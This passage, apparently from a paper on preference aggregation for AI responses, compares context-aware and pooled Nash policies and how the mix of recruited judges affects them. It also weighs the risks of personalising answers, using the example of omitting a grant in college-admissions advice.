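| Whether the user has mathematical training | B (utility 1) | B (utility 2) | C (utility 2) |

The average utility is 5/3 in every case, so it gives no reason to prefer one record to another. But each choice leaves a different group with its second-best response.

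Pooled methods still depend on whom the developer recruits as judges, so refusing to record context does not avoid the problem. In the population of 40% hurried, 35% learners and 25% trained judges, reducing the trained share to 20% would raise the Nash policy's use of the formula from 50% to 60%. A context-aware policy with enough data on every group would not change its response to any user. Recorded contexts can also be inspected and corrected.

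Even accurate context may be a bad reason to change an answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. A developer could let context affect how long and technical an explanation is while keeping its factual claims the same for everyone. Length and content can't always be separated, though, because a shorter answer has to leave something out. In the college-admissions example, omitting the grant for users the system judges to be well off would make most answers more relevant, but a low-income student it misjudged might never learn that the grant exists.
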